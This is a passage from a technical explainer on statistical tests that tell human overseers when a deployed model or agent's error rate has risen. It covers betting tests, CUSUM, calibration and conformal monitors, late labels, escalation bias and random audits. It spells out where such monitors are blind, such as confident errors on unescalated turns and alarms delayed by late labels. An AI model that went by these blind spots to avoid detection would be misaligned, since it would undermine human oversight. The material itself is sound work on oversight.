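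The longer a model's error rate stays within the limit before rising above it, the longer the test takes to raise an alarm. Timans and colleagues give a bound on this delay that grows in proportion to the number of turns before the change.

The user also doesn't know in advance that the error rate will jump to 40%, so they can't calculate the best bet. Timans and colleagues estimate it from the average and variance of the losses so far. Their formula bets nothing while the average is at or below the limit, which protects the wealth during good turns. But the average rises slowly once the model gets worse. After three errors in 15 turns, it is 20%, and the formula gives a bet of about 0.6. Another error then multiplies the wealth by 1.5, compared with 4 for the user who knew about the jump.

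### Restarting the test

CUSUM, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 and that industry uses for quality control, resets the gambler's wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The gambler therefore enters each bet with at least 1, however long the model has performed well. The related Shiryaev–Roberts method adds 1 to the wealth before every bet, which is equivalent to starting a new test at each turn and adding up the wealth of all the tests.

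The proof based on Ville's inequality fails with restarts because the gambler keeps receiving new money. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves a weaker guarantee. The gambler has received at most n units by turn n, so while the error rate is within the limit, the expected wealth at the alarm is at most the expected number of turns until the alarm. The wealth at the alarm is at least 20, so the average time until a false alarm, which statisticians call the average run length, is at least 20 turns.

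A restarted test therefore limits how often false alarms occur, rather than the chance of ever having one. In a long enough stream, it will eventually raise a false alarm. An average can also hide many early alarms if a few very late ones balance them. Ramdas rules this out for CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts by showing that, with a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm by turn t is at most t/b. But for a 20-turn session and a threshold of 20, this limit is 100%. Guaranteeing 5% takes a threshold of 400, which makes the expected delay after the jump 19 turns, slightly longer than without restarting.

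These guarantees cover the worst case, and actual performance is much better. The table gives figures calculated for the running example, with independent errors and a bet of 10/3. The last column includes alarms before the jump, which happen in at most 3% of sessions.

| Alarm rule | False alarm rate over 20 turns with constant 10% errors | Sessions with an alarm by turn 20 if errors jump to 40% at turn 11 |
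|---|---|---|
| One test from turn 1, threshold 20 | 2% | 30% |
| CUSUM, threshold 20 | 8% | 73% |
| CUSUM, threshold 40 | 5% | 64% |
| Alarm at the fifth error | 4% | 60% |

Restarting more than doubles the share of sessions with an alarm, and a threshold of 40 is enough to bring false alarms down to about 5%. But the last row weakens the case for both betting tests, because raising an alarm at the fifth error does almost as well as CUSUM. This rule also has a guarantee, since a fifth error occurs within 20 turns in only 4% of sessions if the chance of an error never exceeds 10%. The guarantee depends on knowing the length of the session. In a 40-turn session, the same rule would have a false alarm rate of 37%, while the single betting test would still be below 5%. An overseer who knows how long sessions last may not need an anytime-valid guarantee, and getting one means giving up some sensitivity.

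A user with enough past data can keep the betting test and lower its threshold. In *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) run the test on past fault-free sessions and record the highest wealth in each. With 99 sessions and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these values. The proof applies the ranking argument from split conformal prediction to whole sessions, so the method also works for a restarted test. A 5% target requires at least 19 fault-free sessions of the same length and kind as the new one. In the running example, the method would set the CUSUM threshold at around 40. For the single test, even a threshold of 15 would raise the share of sessions with an alarm only from 30% to 31%, because the wealth has already fallen so far by turn 10.

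Shin and colleagues note that the user can also start a new test at every turn and still limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, if the initial wealth of all the tests adds up to at most 1. For 20 turns, each test would get 1/20, and the one starting at turn 11 would have to grow by a factor of 400. This takes 19 turns, which is slower than the single test, which takes 17. Splitting the wealth helps only when the jump comes after about 13 good turns, when the session is nearly over.

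In much longer streams, the choice between restarted methods matters less than the size of the change. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower limit on the detection delay of any method with a given average run length, and show that a method for bounded losses can reach it. As the required run length grows, the limit approaches the logarithm of the run length, divided by a KL divergence, like the estimate above. A better test therefore won't detect a rise from 10% to 20% quickly from the errors alone.

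All these calculations use a limit the user fixed in advance. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* that without such a limit, a change after the first observation is practically undetectable, because the data look like a stream that never changed.

### Testing the error rate

Timans and colleagues test whether the chance of an error exceeds the limit at any turn. Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the *average* error rate since the start exceeds the rate on older data by more than a chosen tolerance. They calculate an upper bound on the old rate and a lower bound on the new rate that holds at all times. They raise an alarm when the lower bound on the new rate exceeds the upper bound on the old rate by more than the tolerance.

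When a session starts well, the average error rate can stay below the limit after the current error rate exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 20%. In the running example, the error rate exceeds the limit from turn 11, but the average since turn 1 reaches 20% only at turn 15 and is 25% at turn 20. A test of the average therefore has no violation to detect in turns 11 to 14.

Timans and colleagues tried their betting test on three tasks, with an error limit of 10% and an allowed false alarm rate of 10%. In one, an image classifier had to flag unfamiliar images, and the share of these rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. In another, a model labelled satellite images taken after its training period, and its miss rate fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply. The third was predicting the wear of a ship's gas turbine. A running average of the losses followed the true error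 rate well but raised too many false alarms. The betting test kept false alarms within the allowed rate and had the shortest delays of the methods that did so.

The streams ran for at least 1,500 steps, and each test spent about the first 100 only collecting data. That is five times as long as the whole session in the running example. Timans and colleagues also tested many possible thresholds for the model's decisions at the same time. The false alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so it doesn't cover a user who keeps switching to whichever threshold currently looks safe.

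### Testing calibration

A user who relies on the model's stated confidence may care more about whether that confidence is still accurate than about whether errors exceed the limit ε. For right-or-wrong answers, the user can test this by replacing ε in the bet with the error probability that the model states at each turn. At 90% confidence, the multiplier is 1 + λ(z − 0.1), and at 60% confidence, it is 1 + λ(z − 0.4). The wealth is not expected to grow as long as the stated confidences are accurate.

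The calibration test and the error-rate test can disagree in both directions. Suppose the questions become harder at turn 11, and the model's error rate rises from 10% to 40% while its stated confidence falls to 60%. The model is still calibrated, so the calibration test has nothing to detect. Now suppose the error rate stays at 10%, but the model states 99% confidence from turn 11 on. The error rate is within the limit, but anyone who trusts the stated confidence will check far too few answers. With the best bet, the calibration test would need about 21 labelled turns to detect this overconfidence.

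*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops betting tests for forecasts of numbers, such as temperatures. Each forecast gives a probability for every range of outcomes. Once the outcome is known, the user calculates the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below it, which is called the probability integral transform (PIT). For calibrated forecasts, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 10% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution. The gambler bets that the PIT values will be spread unevenly.

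A sequential test can find faults that a single test at the end would miss. If forecasts are too high for half a year and too low for the other half, the PIT values for the whole year may look evenly spread. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) found that one family of inflation models was badly overconfident during the 2008 financial crisis in the United States and during the rise in inflation after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the full sample often missed the evidence against calibration in such periods.

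Farran's PITMonitor instead tests whether calibration has *changed*. It ranks each new PIT value among all earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. The test bets on ranks that have come up unusually often. A model that is overconfident throughout therefore doesn't trigger an alarm, but one that becomes better calibrated may.

Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of drift. Each stream had 2,500 observations before the drift and 2,500 after. The permitted false alarm rate was 5%.

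| Kind of drift | PITMonitor: average delay | ADWIN: average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 observations | 27 observations |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 observations | 27 observations |
| Spreading from a small group of inputs | 1,919 observations | 115 observations |

PITMonitor raised a false alarm before the drift in 3.8% of streams and detected the drift in the other 96.2%. Every stream eventually produced an alarm, so the detection rate adds no information beyond the false alarm rate. The detection delays are more informative. ADWIN, an older method that compares averages over windows of varying length, had shorter delays in all three cases and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. Its guarantee doesn't cover a whole stream, so its false alarm rate could be higher in longer streams. Four of the other six methods in the comparison, run with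 their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more.

PITMonitor is a poor fit for a 20-turn session because it sorts the ranks into 100 bins and needs roughly the first 100 observations to become sensitive. A long stable period also slows detection, because the monitor bases its bets on the old pattern.

### Testing for any change in the data

Conformal test martingales test for any departure from exchangeability. At each turn, the user calculates the share of scores so far, including the new one, that are higher than the new score, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The gambler bets that it will be unusually low or high.

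Conformal tests can be fast because they use scores, which contain more information than a record of hits and misses. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared them with Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tests the miss rate, on three datasets in which the relationship between inputs and answers changed. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the conformal tests took between 115 and 192 observations on average to detect the change, while the miss-rate tests took between 475 and 813. The gap was much smaller when both methods restarted and had the same average run length, with the conformal tests taking 102 to 157 observations and the miss-rate tests taking 111 to 193.

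However, these tests also react to harmless changes. Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in medical spending data in a way that didn't reduce coverage, and the standard conformal test still raised an alarm. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), when scores shifted in a way that left every miss unchanged, a conformal test raised an alarm 96.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a test that counted misses.

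WATCH is designed to ignore such changes. It estimates how the mix of inputs has shifted and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If the weighted scores look normal, it raises no alarm. A second test, which uses only the inputs, helps find the cause of an alarm. An alarm from the main test alone suggests that the relationship between questions and right answers has changed, while alarms from both tests suggest that the inputs are too unfamiliar for reweighting to handle.

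Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theory, which had left out a condition. The missing condition is that the next case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Order matters in a conversation, so even a session with a steady 10% error rate can violate the hypothesis that a conformal test checks. An alarm would then be statistically correct, but it would not be a reason for the human to take over.

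These tests also become slower to raise an alarm after a long stable period. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves that the standard version's delay grows at least in proportion to the time before the change, and proposes a method whose delay grows only with the logarithm of that time.

The table compares the three kinds of test, assuming the session is long enough to detect each fault.

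| What happens in the session | Test of the error rate | Test of stated confidence | Test for any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise to 40%, confidence falls to 60% | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Errors stay at 10%, confidence rises to 99% | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm if the scores depend on confidence |
| Scores shift, but errors and calibration stay the same | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Errors are 40% from the first turn to the last | Alarm | Alarm if confidence is too high | No alarm |

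The test of the error rate is usually the best choice for deciding when a human should take over, because it raises an alarm in both cases where the model errs too often and in neither of the others. The other tests can help the human decide what to do next. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates two faults in models that predict which mortgages customers will repay early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance and the model underestimates the total, though it may still rank the loans correctly. Xu therefore tests the total and the ranking separately. The ranking test takes the number of repayments in each month as given and checks which loans were repaid. On data from 2016 to 2025, the test of the total exceeded its threshold, but the main test of the relation between scores and repayments did not. This suggests adjusting the overall level of the predictions before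 replacing the model.

### How betting relates to the adaptive update

The adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès and the betting test both use the difference between the observed error and its limit. The rule changes its level by γ(α − err), and the bet depends on z − ε, which has the opposite sign. Timans and colleagues therefore interpret the adaptive rule as an informal test that uses accumulated evidence to enlarge its prediction sets, whereas the betting test uses it to decide when to raise an alarm.

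Timans and colleagues also give a threshold for a test that adds up z − ε, which is less efficient than multiplying as the betting test does. At turn 20, with a 5% false alarm rate and equal weights, the additive test needs 13 errors to raise an alarm, whereas the betting test raises one at the sixth error if that error comes by turn 19.

The two methods can also interfere with each other, because a test that counts misses detects no problem once the adaptive rule has brought the miss rate back to 10%. A user who wants both should apply the test to something the rule doesn't change, such as whether the model's top answer is right.

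### Why the absence of an alarm proves little

The guarantee limits false alarms in sessions where the model is working well, but doesn't ensure an alarm when it isn't. In the running example, the single betting test raises an alarm in 2% of sessions with a constant error rate, 30% of those where the error rate jumps to 40%, and 6% of those where it rises only to 20%.

Suppose one session in five contains the jump to 40%. If a session ends without an alarm, the chance that it contained the jump falls from 20% to about 15%. The missing alarm is some evidence against a jump, but not enough for the human to trust the session's last ten answers.

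To get evidence that the model *is* reliable, the user would have to reverse the bet. Timans and colleagues describe such a test, which multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(ε − z), so the wealth grows when answers are right. To keep the wealth from becoming negative, λ can be at most 1/(1 − ε). With a limit of 10%, each right answer therefore multiplies the wealth by at most 1.11, and reaching 20 takes 29 right answers in a row. A session of 20 turns is too short to show, at this standard of evidence, that the error rate is below 10%, even if every answer is right. In a longer session, the conclusion applies to later turns only if the error rate stays the same.

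## When labels arrive late

The updates and tests described so far use each label before the next turn begins. In practice, a test suite may run for ten minutes, an expert may have a queue of other cases, and a customer may not complain until the next day. The agent keeps working in the meantime, so the overseer's latest evidence is about the model as it was several turns ago.

With a delay of τ turns, the label for turn 1 arrives just before turn 1 + τ. A delay of one is the usual case. With a delay of five, the label for turn 1 arrives in time for the set at turn 6.

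### Splitting the update into sequences

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse the most direct way to extend the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès to late labels:

level at turn t + τ = level at turn t + γ(α − errₜ).

With a delay of five turns, the level at turn 6 depends only on the level at turn 1 and on whether the set at turn 1 missed. The rule therefore splits into five separate sequences, each updated once every five turns.

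| Sequence | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fourth turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

Within each sequence, the rule works as it does without a delay, so the original proof applies to each one separately. If all sequences start at the same level, adding up the results gives a bound on the coverage error that is τ times the original. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the bound after 200 turns is 0.095 for a delay of one and 0.475 for a delay of five. Guaranteed coverage falls from 80.5% to 42.5% because each sequence has only 40 turns in which to adjust the level.

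In the running example, each sequence has only two turns after the jump. The sets at turns 11 to 15 depend only on labels from before the jump, and each set at turns 16 to 20 depends on just one label from after it. Under the same assumptions as before, the last ten turns contain about 3.7 misses on average, hardly fewer than with a fixed threshold.

El Halabi and Brandt also extend the formula for the best step size so that it depends on how much the ideal level changes over τ turns instead of one. If the ideal level falls by 0.075 once every 20 turns, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.19 for a delay of five turns, up from 0.09. A single miss at turn 1 would then produce full sets at turns 6, 11 and 16, whatever happened at the turns in between.

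### Keeping one threshold for all labels

The user doesn't have to split the labels up. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, analyse an update that keeps one threshold and applies each label when it arrives. A miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α) and a success lowers it by ηα, where η is the step size. The share of misses over T turns then differs from α by at most

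B/(ηT) + (maximum delay + 1)/T,

where B is the highest possible score. Wang and Simeone count delays from zero, so the maximum delay is 4 if the label for turn 1 arrives just before turn 6.

The second term is small because late labels can push the threshold only a limited distance outside the range from 0 to B. Once the threshold exceeds B, every set contains every possible answer and can't miss. Only misses from turns whose labels are still outstanding can then raise it, and there are at most (maximum delay + 1) of those. The same reasoning limits how far it can fall below zero.

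With B = 1, η = 0.05 and 200 turns, the bound is 0.105 without a delay and 0.125 with a delay of five. The 0.125 is not directly comparable with 0.475 because the two step sizes are on different scales. A γ of 0.05 changes the level, which is a share of the calibration scores, while an η of 0.05 changes the threshold, which is itself a score. The same η can change the sets a lot or hardly at all, depending on how closely the scores are packed. We can still compare how the delay affects each bound. It multiplies the whole bound for the split update but adds only 0.02 for the shared one.

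To put both designs on one scale, we can apply the shared update to the level, with γ = 0.05 throughout.

| Update rule | Most misses possible in 20 turns | Average misses in turns 11–20 of the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels before the next turn | 4 | 2.4 |
| Delay of five, one shared level | 8 | 3.2 |
| Delay of five, five separate levels | 15 | 3.7 |
| Fixed threshold | 20 | 4 |

A shared level is better in both columns because a miss at turn 11 enlarges all the sets from turn 16 on. With separate levels, it enlarges only the set at turn 16.

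The shared level can also overcorrect. If the first seven sets all miss, the level falls below zero after three labels arrive. By then the other four misses have already happened, and their labels lower it to −0.215. It then takes 43 successes to return to zero, so a human would have to look at full sets for the rest of the session, even if the model had recovered by turn 8.

Tu and Giesecke's method, which borrows scores from parallel sessions, also works with longer delays, as long as they have a fixed maximum. It helps most when the other sessions' labels arrive sooner than the target's, so it helps less when all the sessions wait for the same reviewers and their labels are equally late.

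### Whether a late label is still useful

A label that arrives ten turns late may be nearly as useful as a fresh one if the model changes slowly, or worthless if it changes fast. El Halabi and Brandt measure this with the delay-to-memory ratio, which is the delay divided by how long past errors stay informative. They define this memory as the number of steps it takes for a past error's correlation with the present one to fall to about 37%. For example, if each prediction error is 95% of the previous one plus some noise, the memory is about 19.5 steps. A delay of five steps then gives a ratio of 0.26, and 77% of the correlation remains when the label arrives.

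El Halabi and Brandt tested the ratio on simulated prediction errors, mostly in runs of 7,000 steps with delays from 1 to 40. They measured performance by adding the width of each prediction interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it. If the ratio explains performance, slow and fast processes with the same ratio should get similar results. They therefore compared how much results varied among cases with similar ratios and among cases with similar raw delays.

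The ratio worked best when the errors themselves carried over from step to step, reducing this variation by 79%. In these simulations, the adaptive rule usually did better than on independent errors when the ratio was below 1. Above 1, the advantage disappeared and the best step size was close to the smallest one tested. The reduction was 46% when only the typical size of the errors carried over. When the process switched at random between two states, the reduction was 9% to 27%, depending on what changed between them.

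In the switching simulations, the ratio predicted much better whether scaling each interval by the noise level at forecast time would help. It reduced the variation in that benefit by more than 80%. But these tests gave the method the true noise level, which a real user doesn't know.

A session in which a model suddenly gets worse and later recovers is most like the switching process, for which the ratio is only a rough guide. Suppose good and bad periods last ten turns on average and end at random. The memory is then about 4.5 turns, and a delay of five turns gives a ratio of 1.1. When the label arrives, there is a 34% chance that the model is in the other state. With a delay of ten turns, the chance is 45%, close to the 50% at which the label would give no information about the current state.

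Suppose the error rate is high from turn 6 to turn 15 and normal otherwise. With a delay of five turns, labels from the bad period first affect the set at turn 11, when half the period is over. They keep arriving until just before turn 20, so the sets may still be too large after the model has recovered. With a delay of ten, the first of these labels affects the set at turn 16, so the correction enlarges the sets only after the bad period, when they don't need to be larger.

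El Halabi and Brandt also simulated sudden shifts. Longer delays generally made the drop in coverage deeper, but the drop didn't last steadily longer as the delay grew. For their largest shift in the average error, coverage took 102 steps to recover with a delay of 1, 131 with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. One reason may be that they chose the step size separately for each delay and used larger steps for the longest delays. They counted coverage as recovered when its average over 100 steps returned to 89%, so even a short cluster of misses could take about 100 steps to drop out of the average. These figures can't show what happens in the first ten turns after a jump.

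### When only a few cases can stay open

When delays are long, a user has to keep track of many unlabeled cases at once. Wang and Simeone consider a user who can keep at most K cases open. If the user closes a case before its label arrives, the label is lost.

Keeping only the K most recent cases open fails if most labels take longer than K turns, because the user closes those cases before their labels arrive. Wang and Simeone's method, CA-OCRC, instead draws a random time limit for each new case and opens the case if a slot is free. The case stays open until the label arrives or the limit runs out. If the user knows only the maximum delay, the version that minimises Wang and Simeone's bound sets each case's limit to the maximum delay with some probability p and otherwise doesn't open the case.

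CA-OCRC gives more weight to the labels that arrive to make up for those that are lost. If p is 1/4, each label counts four times, so on average the threshold moves as far as it would if every label arrived. But a single miss also moves it four times as far, which makes the sets less stable. A higher p brings in more labels but fills the slots more often, and the weights don't correct for cases that arrive when no slot is free. CA-OCRC skips full and empty sets because their outcome is known without a label.

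The gap between the average loss and the target shrinks at the rate (maximum delay / T)^(K/(K+1)), where K is the number of slots and T is the total number of turns. With a maximum delay of 20 turns and T = 2,000, the rate is 0.1 for one slot and 0.025 for four, compared with 0.01 for unlimited slots. The number of slots needed to match the unlimited rate grows only with the logarithm of T divided by the maximum delay. If the delays are independent draws from a known distribution, the average delay replaces the maximum.

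These figures leave out a constant of about 6.4. With the constant included, the bound is above 1 for any 20-turn session with a delay of five, so it guarantees nothing for those sessions. The bound also applies to the loss averaged over the random choice of cases, so the loss in a single session can exceed it. An overseer could still use the method across hundreds of sessions that share a threshold.

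In one experiment, Wang and Simeone ran a question-answering system on 3,610 questions. The loss was one minus the word overlap between a reference answer and the best answer in the set, and the target loss was 0.3. Simulated delays averaged 30 questions and never exceeded 100. When the system kept only the most recent cases open, its loss stayed close to 1 with up to four slots, and it needed 16 slots to get near the target. CA-OCRC moved towards the target even with one slot and reached it faster with more. With 32 slots, the version that used the delay distribution produced sets almost as small as with unlimited slots.

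That version depends on independent delays, which is doubtful for human reviewers because a backlog slows many cases at once. When Wang and Simeone made the delays rise and fall together over long periods in an image classification test with four slots, that version's loss approached twice the target. The version that uses only the maximum delay stayed close to the target, but its sets were larger than with unlimited tracking.

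### Why overlapping evidence breaks a sequential test

Late labels cause a different problem for betting tests, which multiply the evidence from each turn. If the chance of an error is at most 10% given *every* earlier outcome, including those not yet labeled, a fixed delay only postpones the alarm. The false alarm guarantee still holds if the test fixes each bet before its turn and multiplies the results in turn order.

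Errors whose labels have not yet arrived often depend on each other. Suppose the agent reads a file before turn 11 and has a 10% chance of misreading it. If it misreads the file, turns 11, 12 and 13 are all wrong; otherwise they are all right. Given the labels available at the time, each turn has a 10% chance of an error, so each bet is fair on its own. With the earlier bet of 10/3, however, the three turns together multiply the wealth by 64 in 10% of cases and by 0.30 in the rest, so the expected multiplier is 6.7 instead of 1. A test that starts at turn 11 with a wealth of 1 and an alarm at 20 would raise an alarm 10% of the time, twice the permitted rate.

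Arnold and colleagues faced this problem with weather forecasts. Forecasts made several days ahead overlap when they are issued on consecutive days, so one unexpected storm can make them all wrong. They split the evidence into the same kind of sequences that El Halabi and Brandt's update uses. With a delay of five turns, the test multiplies the evidence from turns 1, 6, 11 and 16, does the same for the other four sequences, and averages the five results.

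The average is valid evidence at any turn chosen in advance, but not if the user stops as soon as it looks high, because outstanding labels may be related to those that have just arrived. Arnold and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this:

- The user can decide to stop, wait for the labels still outstanding, and judge the average only then. With a 5% false alarm rate, the average still has to be at least 20, but the decision comes four turns later.
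- The user can raise an alarm immediately if the average would stay above 20 even with the worst possible outcome for each outstanding bet. With a bet of 10/3, that outcome multiplies the wealth by 2/3, so the average has to reach 30. With bolder bets, the worst outcome can bring the wealth close to zero, and the required average becomes very high.
- The user can record the highest wealth each sequence has reached, average these peaks, and raise the threshold by a factor of e × ln τ, where e is about 2.72. For a delay of five, the threshold rises from 20 to about 88.

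All three are too weak for a short session. If the model gets the first ten turns right and the next ten wrong, each sequence has two right answers followed by two errors, so its wealth ends at (2/3)² × 4² = 7.1. That is below all three thresholds, even after every label has arrived. A single product over all the turns would pass 20 once the label for turn 16 arrived.

Grob and colleagues used the third method for inflation forecasts 3, 6 and 12 months ahead and describe it as less powerful than the standard rule. It also leaves little data in each sequence. At the 12-month horizon, splitting their roughly 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area leaves about 14 per sequence. Their rank-based tests use the first ten forecasts in each sequence only to estimate the bets, which leaves about four as evidence.

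### Counting labels in order of arrival

If delays vary, a test that multiplies evidence in the order of the turns can't use a label until all earlier labels have arrived. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* proves that, under certain conditions, a test can instead use labels as they arrive and keep a single running product. The system must not change, its misses must be independent, the probability of a miss must be no higher than the limit on the miss rate, and the delays must be unrelated to the misses. The test must also fix its bet before each batch of labels arrives. In simulations with seven patterns of delay, the false alarm rate was between 1.9% and 2.2%, below the limit of 5%.

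This avoids the loss of power from splitting the evidence. But misses aren't independent when a model makes more errors after its first one, and the condition on delays is hard to meet. A right answer may pass its tests within seconds, while a subtle bug shows up only when a later step fails.

When labels for errors tend to arrive later than labels for right answers, the delay is evidence about the outcome. Suppose half of the right answers are labeled immediately and the other half after five turns, while errors are always labeled after five turns. If the model errs 10% of the time, 18% of the late labels are errors. A test that bets on late labels as if their error rate were 10% can therefore have positive expected winnings even though the model is within its limit.

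In the extreme case where every right answer gets its label immediately, a late label always means an error. A test that bets nothing on prompt labels and the maximum on late ones would multiply its wealth by 10 with each late label and raise an alarm at the second. It would raise that alarm by the end of turn 20 in 49% of sessions with a constant 10% error rate.

If the bet is the same on every label, errors that arrive late make the wealth misleadingly low but don't cause extra false alarms. In the running example, the right answers from turns 11 to 15 would arrive first, and the errors from those turns would start arriving only at turn 16. The right answers, three on average, would shrink the wealth to 30% of its previous value just as the model gets worse.

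The reverse pattern does cause false alarms, even with a constant bet. Suppose failed tests show up immediately, but correct answers are confirmed only after the session. Then every label that arrives during the session marks an error, and the wealth passes 20 at the third one. In a session with a constant 10% error rate, this false alarm occurs 32% of the time.

An overseer can remove the clue by holding every label until the maximum delay has passed, so that all labels are equally late. This makes every alarm as slow as the slowest label. The shared-threshold update doesn't need this step, because its bound holds for any delays up to the maximum, including delays that depend on the outcome.

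### What a delay of five costs in the running example

When labels arrive five turns late, a betting test that happens to start at turn 11 is expected to raise its alarm at about turn 24, after the session has ended, instead of about turn 20. For a test that starts at turn 1, the expected alarm moves from turn 27 to turn 31.

Some sessions still trigger an alarm in time because they have more errors than expected. By the end of turn 20, the overseer has labels for turns 1 to 16, and only six of those come from after the jump.

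| Alarm rule | Alarm by the end of turn 20, no delay | Alarm by the end of turn 20, delay of five |
|---|---|---|
| One betting test from turn 1, threshold 20 | 30% | 11% |
| CUSUM, threshold 40 | 64% | 37% |
| Alarm at the fifth error | 60% | 23% |

These figures assume independent errors and the same delay for every label. CUSUM now does clearly better than waiting for five errors, because it can raise an alarm after three errors in four turns. Lowering the threshold to four errors wouldn't solve this, because the false alarm rate over 16 labels would be 7%.

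An alarm at turn 24 is too late for the human to take over, but it can still prevent harm if nobody has acted on the session's results yet. For example, a coding agent's changes could be held back until the last labels arrive. If an agent has already sent emails or moved money, the human can only try to repair the damage.

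## When labels are missing or come only from escalated cases

Most turns in most sessions never get a label, even a late one, because nobody has time to check them. The labels that exist come largely from escalated turns, so they mostly cover turns where the model's confidence was low and leave out those where it was high.

### What escalation hides

Suppose the model in the running example becomes confidently wrong at turn 11. The table totals 100 sessions, so each half contains 1,000 turns. In each half, the model is unsure at 200 turns, and the system escalates these to a human, who labels them.

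| | Turns 1–10 | Turns 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 200 escalated turns | 60 | 60 |
| Errors on the 800 other turns | 40 | 340 |
| Actual error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Error rate among labelled turns | 30% | 30% |

The actual error rate quadruples, but the labelled error rate stays the same, because all 300 extra errors fall on turns that nobody looked at. Even before the jump, a betting test with a limit of 10% would treat the 30% labelled error rate as a violation and raise a false alarm after about 23 escalated turns on average. Raising the limit to 30% would stop the false alarms, but the test still couldn't detect the jump.

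Adaptive prediction sets have the same weakness. A turn without a label produces no update, so the long-run guarantee covers only the escalated turns. Those turns have large sets, which usually contain the right answer. Each time one does, the rule makes the next sets smaller. More turns then get a single-answer set that no human sees, so the rule can stop receiving labels.

Even when every label is available, the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to single-answer sets taken alone. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) solves this by updating the threshold only on single-answer cases. An overseer who labels only escalated turns can't use this method because they have no labels for the single-answer cases.

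Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, measured a similar bias in systems that choose between actions. A shopping site, for example, only has data on how a customer reacts to the product it showed. In one simulation, some actions had only a 0.1% chance of being chosen. The ordinary adaptive rule was set to 90% coverage but covered only about 42% of the outcomes that the worst-served action would have had. Qiao and colleagues also proved that more data doesn't always close such a gap. But on data based on a real shopping site and on US share returns, the gap was only about 2.5 percentage points without any correction, so the size of the bias has to be measured for each system.

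### Checking turns at random

The main fix is to check some turns at random, including turns where the model is confident. If a turn has probability p of being checked, the user divides its update by p, which is called inverse-probability weighting. Wang and Simeone's method does much the same to make up for lost labels. At p = 0.1, a checked turn counts ten times because it also represents nine similar turns that nobody checked.

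In the table above, suppose the human still labels every escalated turn and also audits a random 10% of the others. After the jump, the audits should find about 34 of the 340 confident errors. Each gets a weight of ten, so the estimate is 60 + 340 = 400 errors in 1,000 turns, which matches the true count. Without the weights, the measured error rate would rise from 23% before the jump to 34% after it (94 errors in 280 labelled turns), which is about a third of the true increase.

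*PinSieve* (2026) describes a company's system for checking content quality, in which reviewers label most of the escalated items and audit a sample of those that the system passed. To estimate how many bad items got through, the company weights each audited item by one over its audit probability. It also caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but can bring back some of the bias that the weighting removes.

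The weights work only if the user knows each answer's probability of being labeled and none of these probabilities is zero. When Qiao and colleagues gave their weighted method the wrong probabilities, its largest coverage gap was 25 percentage points, as bad as with no correction. With the correct probabilities, the gap in a comparable simulation was about 2 points. An overseer who picks audits with a random number generator knows the probabilities exactly. Nobody knows them for customer complaints, which also depend on whether the answer was wrong, so weighting can't turn complaints into a fair sample.

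### What random audits can do in 20 turns

The estimate of 400 errors came from 100 sessions. With an audit probability of p = 0.1, a 20-turn session has two audited turns on average, and 12% of such sessions have none.

Each update is also ten times larger, so at γ = 0.05 an audited turn moves the adaptive rule's level as far as γ = 0.5 would without the weights. After one audited miss, it takes seven audited successes, or about 70 turns, for the sets to return to normal, so every remaining set in the session lists all eight answers. This happens before turn 11 in about 11% of sessions, while the model is still working well.

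In the other sessions, the audits find only successes or nothing at all, so the level stays the same or rises. Under the same assumptions as before, but with labels only from audits, the last ten turns contain about 4.1 misses on average, compared with 2.4 when every turn is labeled and 4 with a fixed threshold. At this audit rate, the overseer would do as well by leaving the threshold fixed.

A betting test doesn't need the weights if every turn is equally likely to be audited. The choice of turns is then unrelated to the errors, so the test can bet on the audited turns and ignore the rest without raising its false alarm rate. But it still needs about 10 labelled turns to detect a jump in the error rate to 40%, which takes about 100 turns at p = 0.1. With the earlier bet and threshold, an alarm requires at least three labelled errors, and only about 1% of the example's sessions contain that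 many. Audits at this rate can show that a model tends to get worse late in its sessions, but they will almost never detect the change in time to act on it within a particular session.

### Guarantees when labels arrive at random

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, worked out the guarantee for randomly missing labels. Their main method, intermittent quantile tracking, adjusts the threshold directly and divides each observed update by p. For the version that adjusts the level, the share of misses differs from α by at most

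(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ/p) / (γT),

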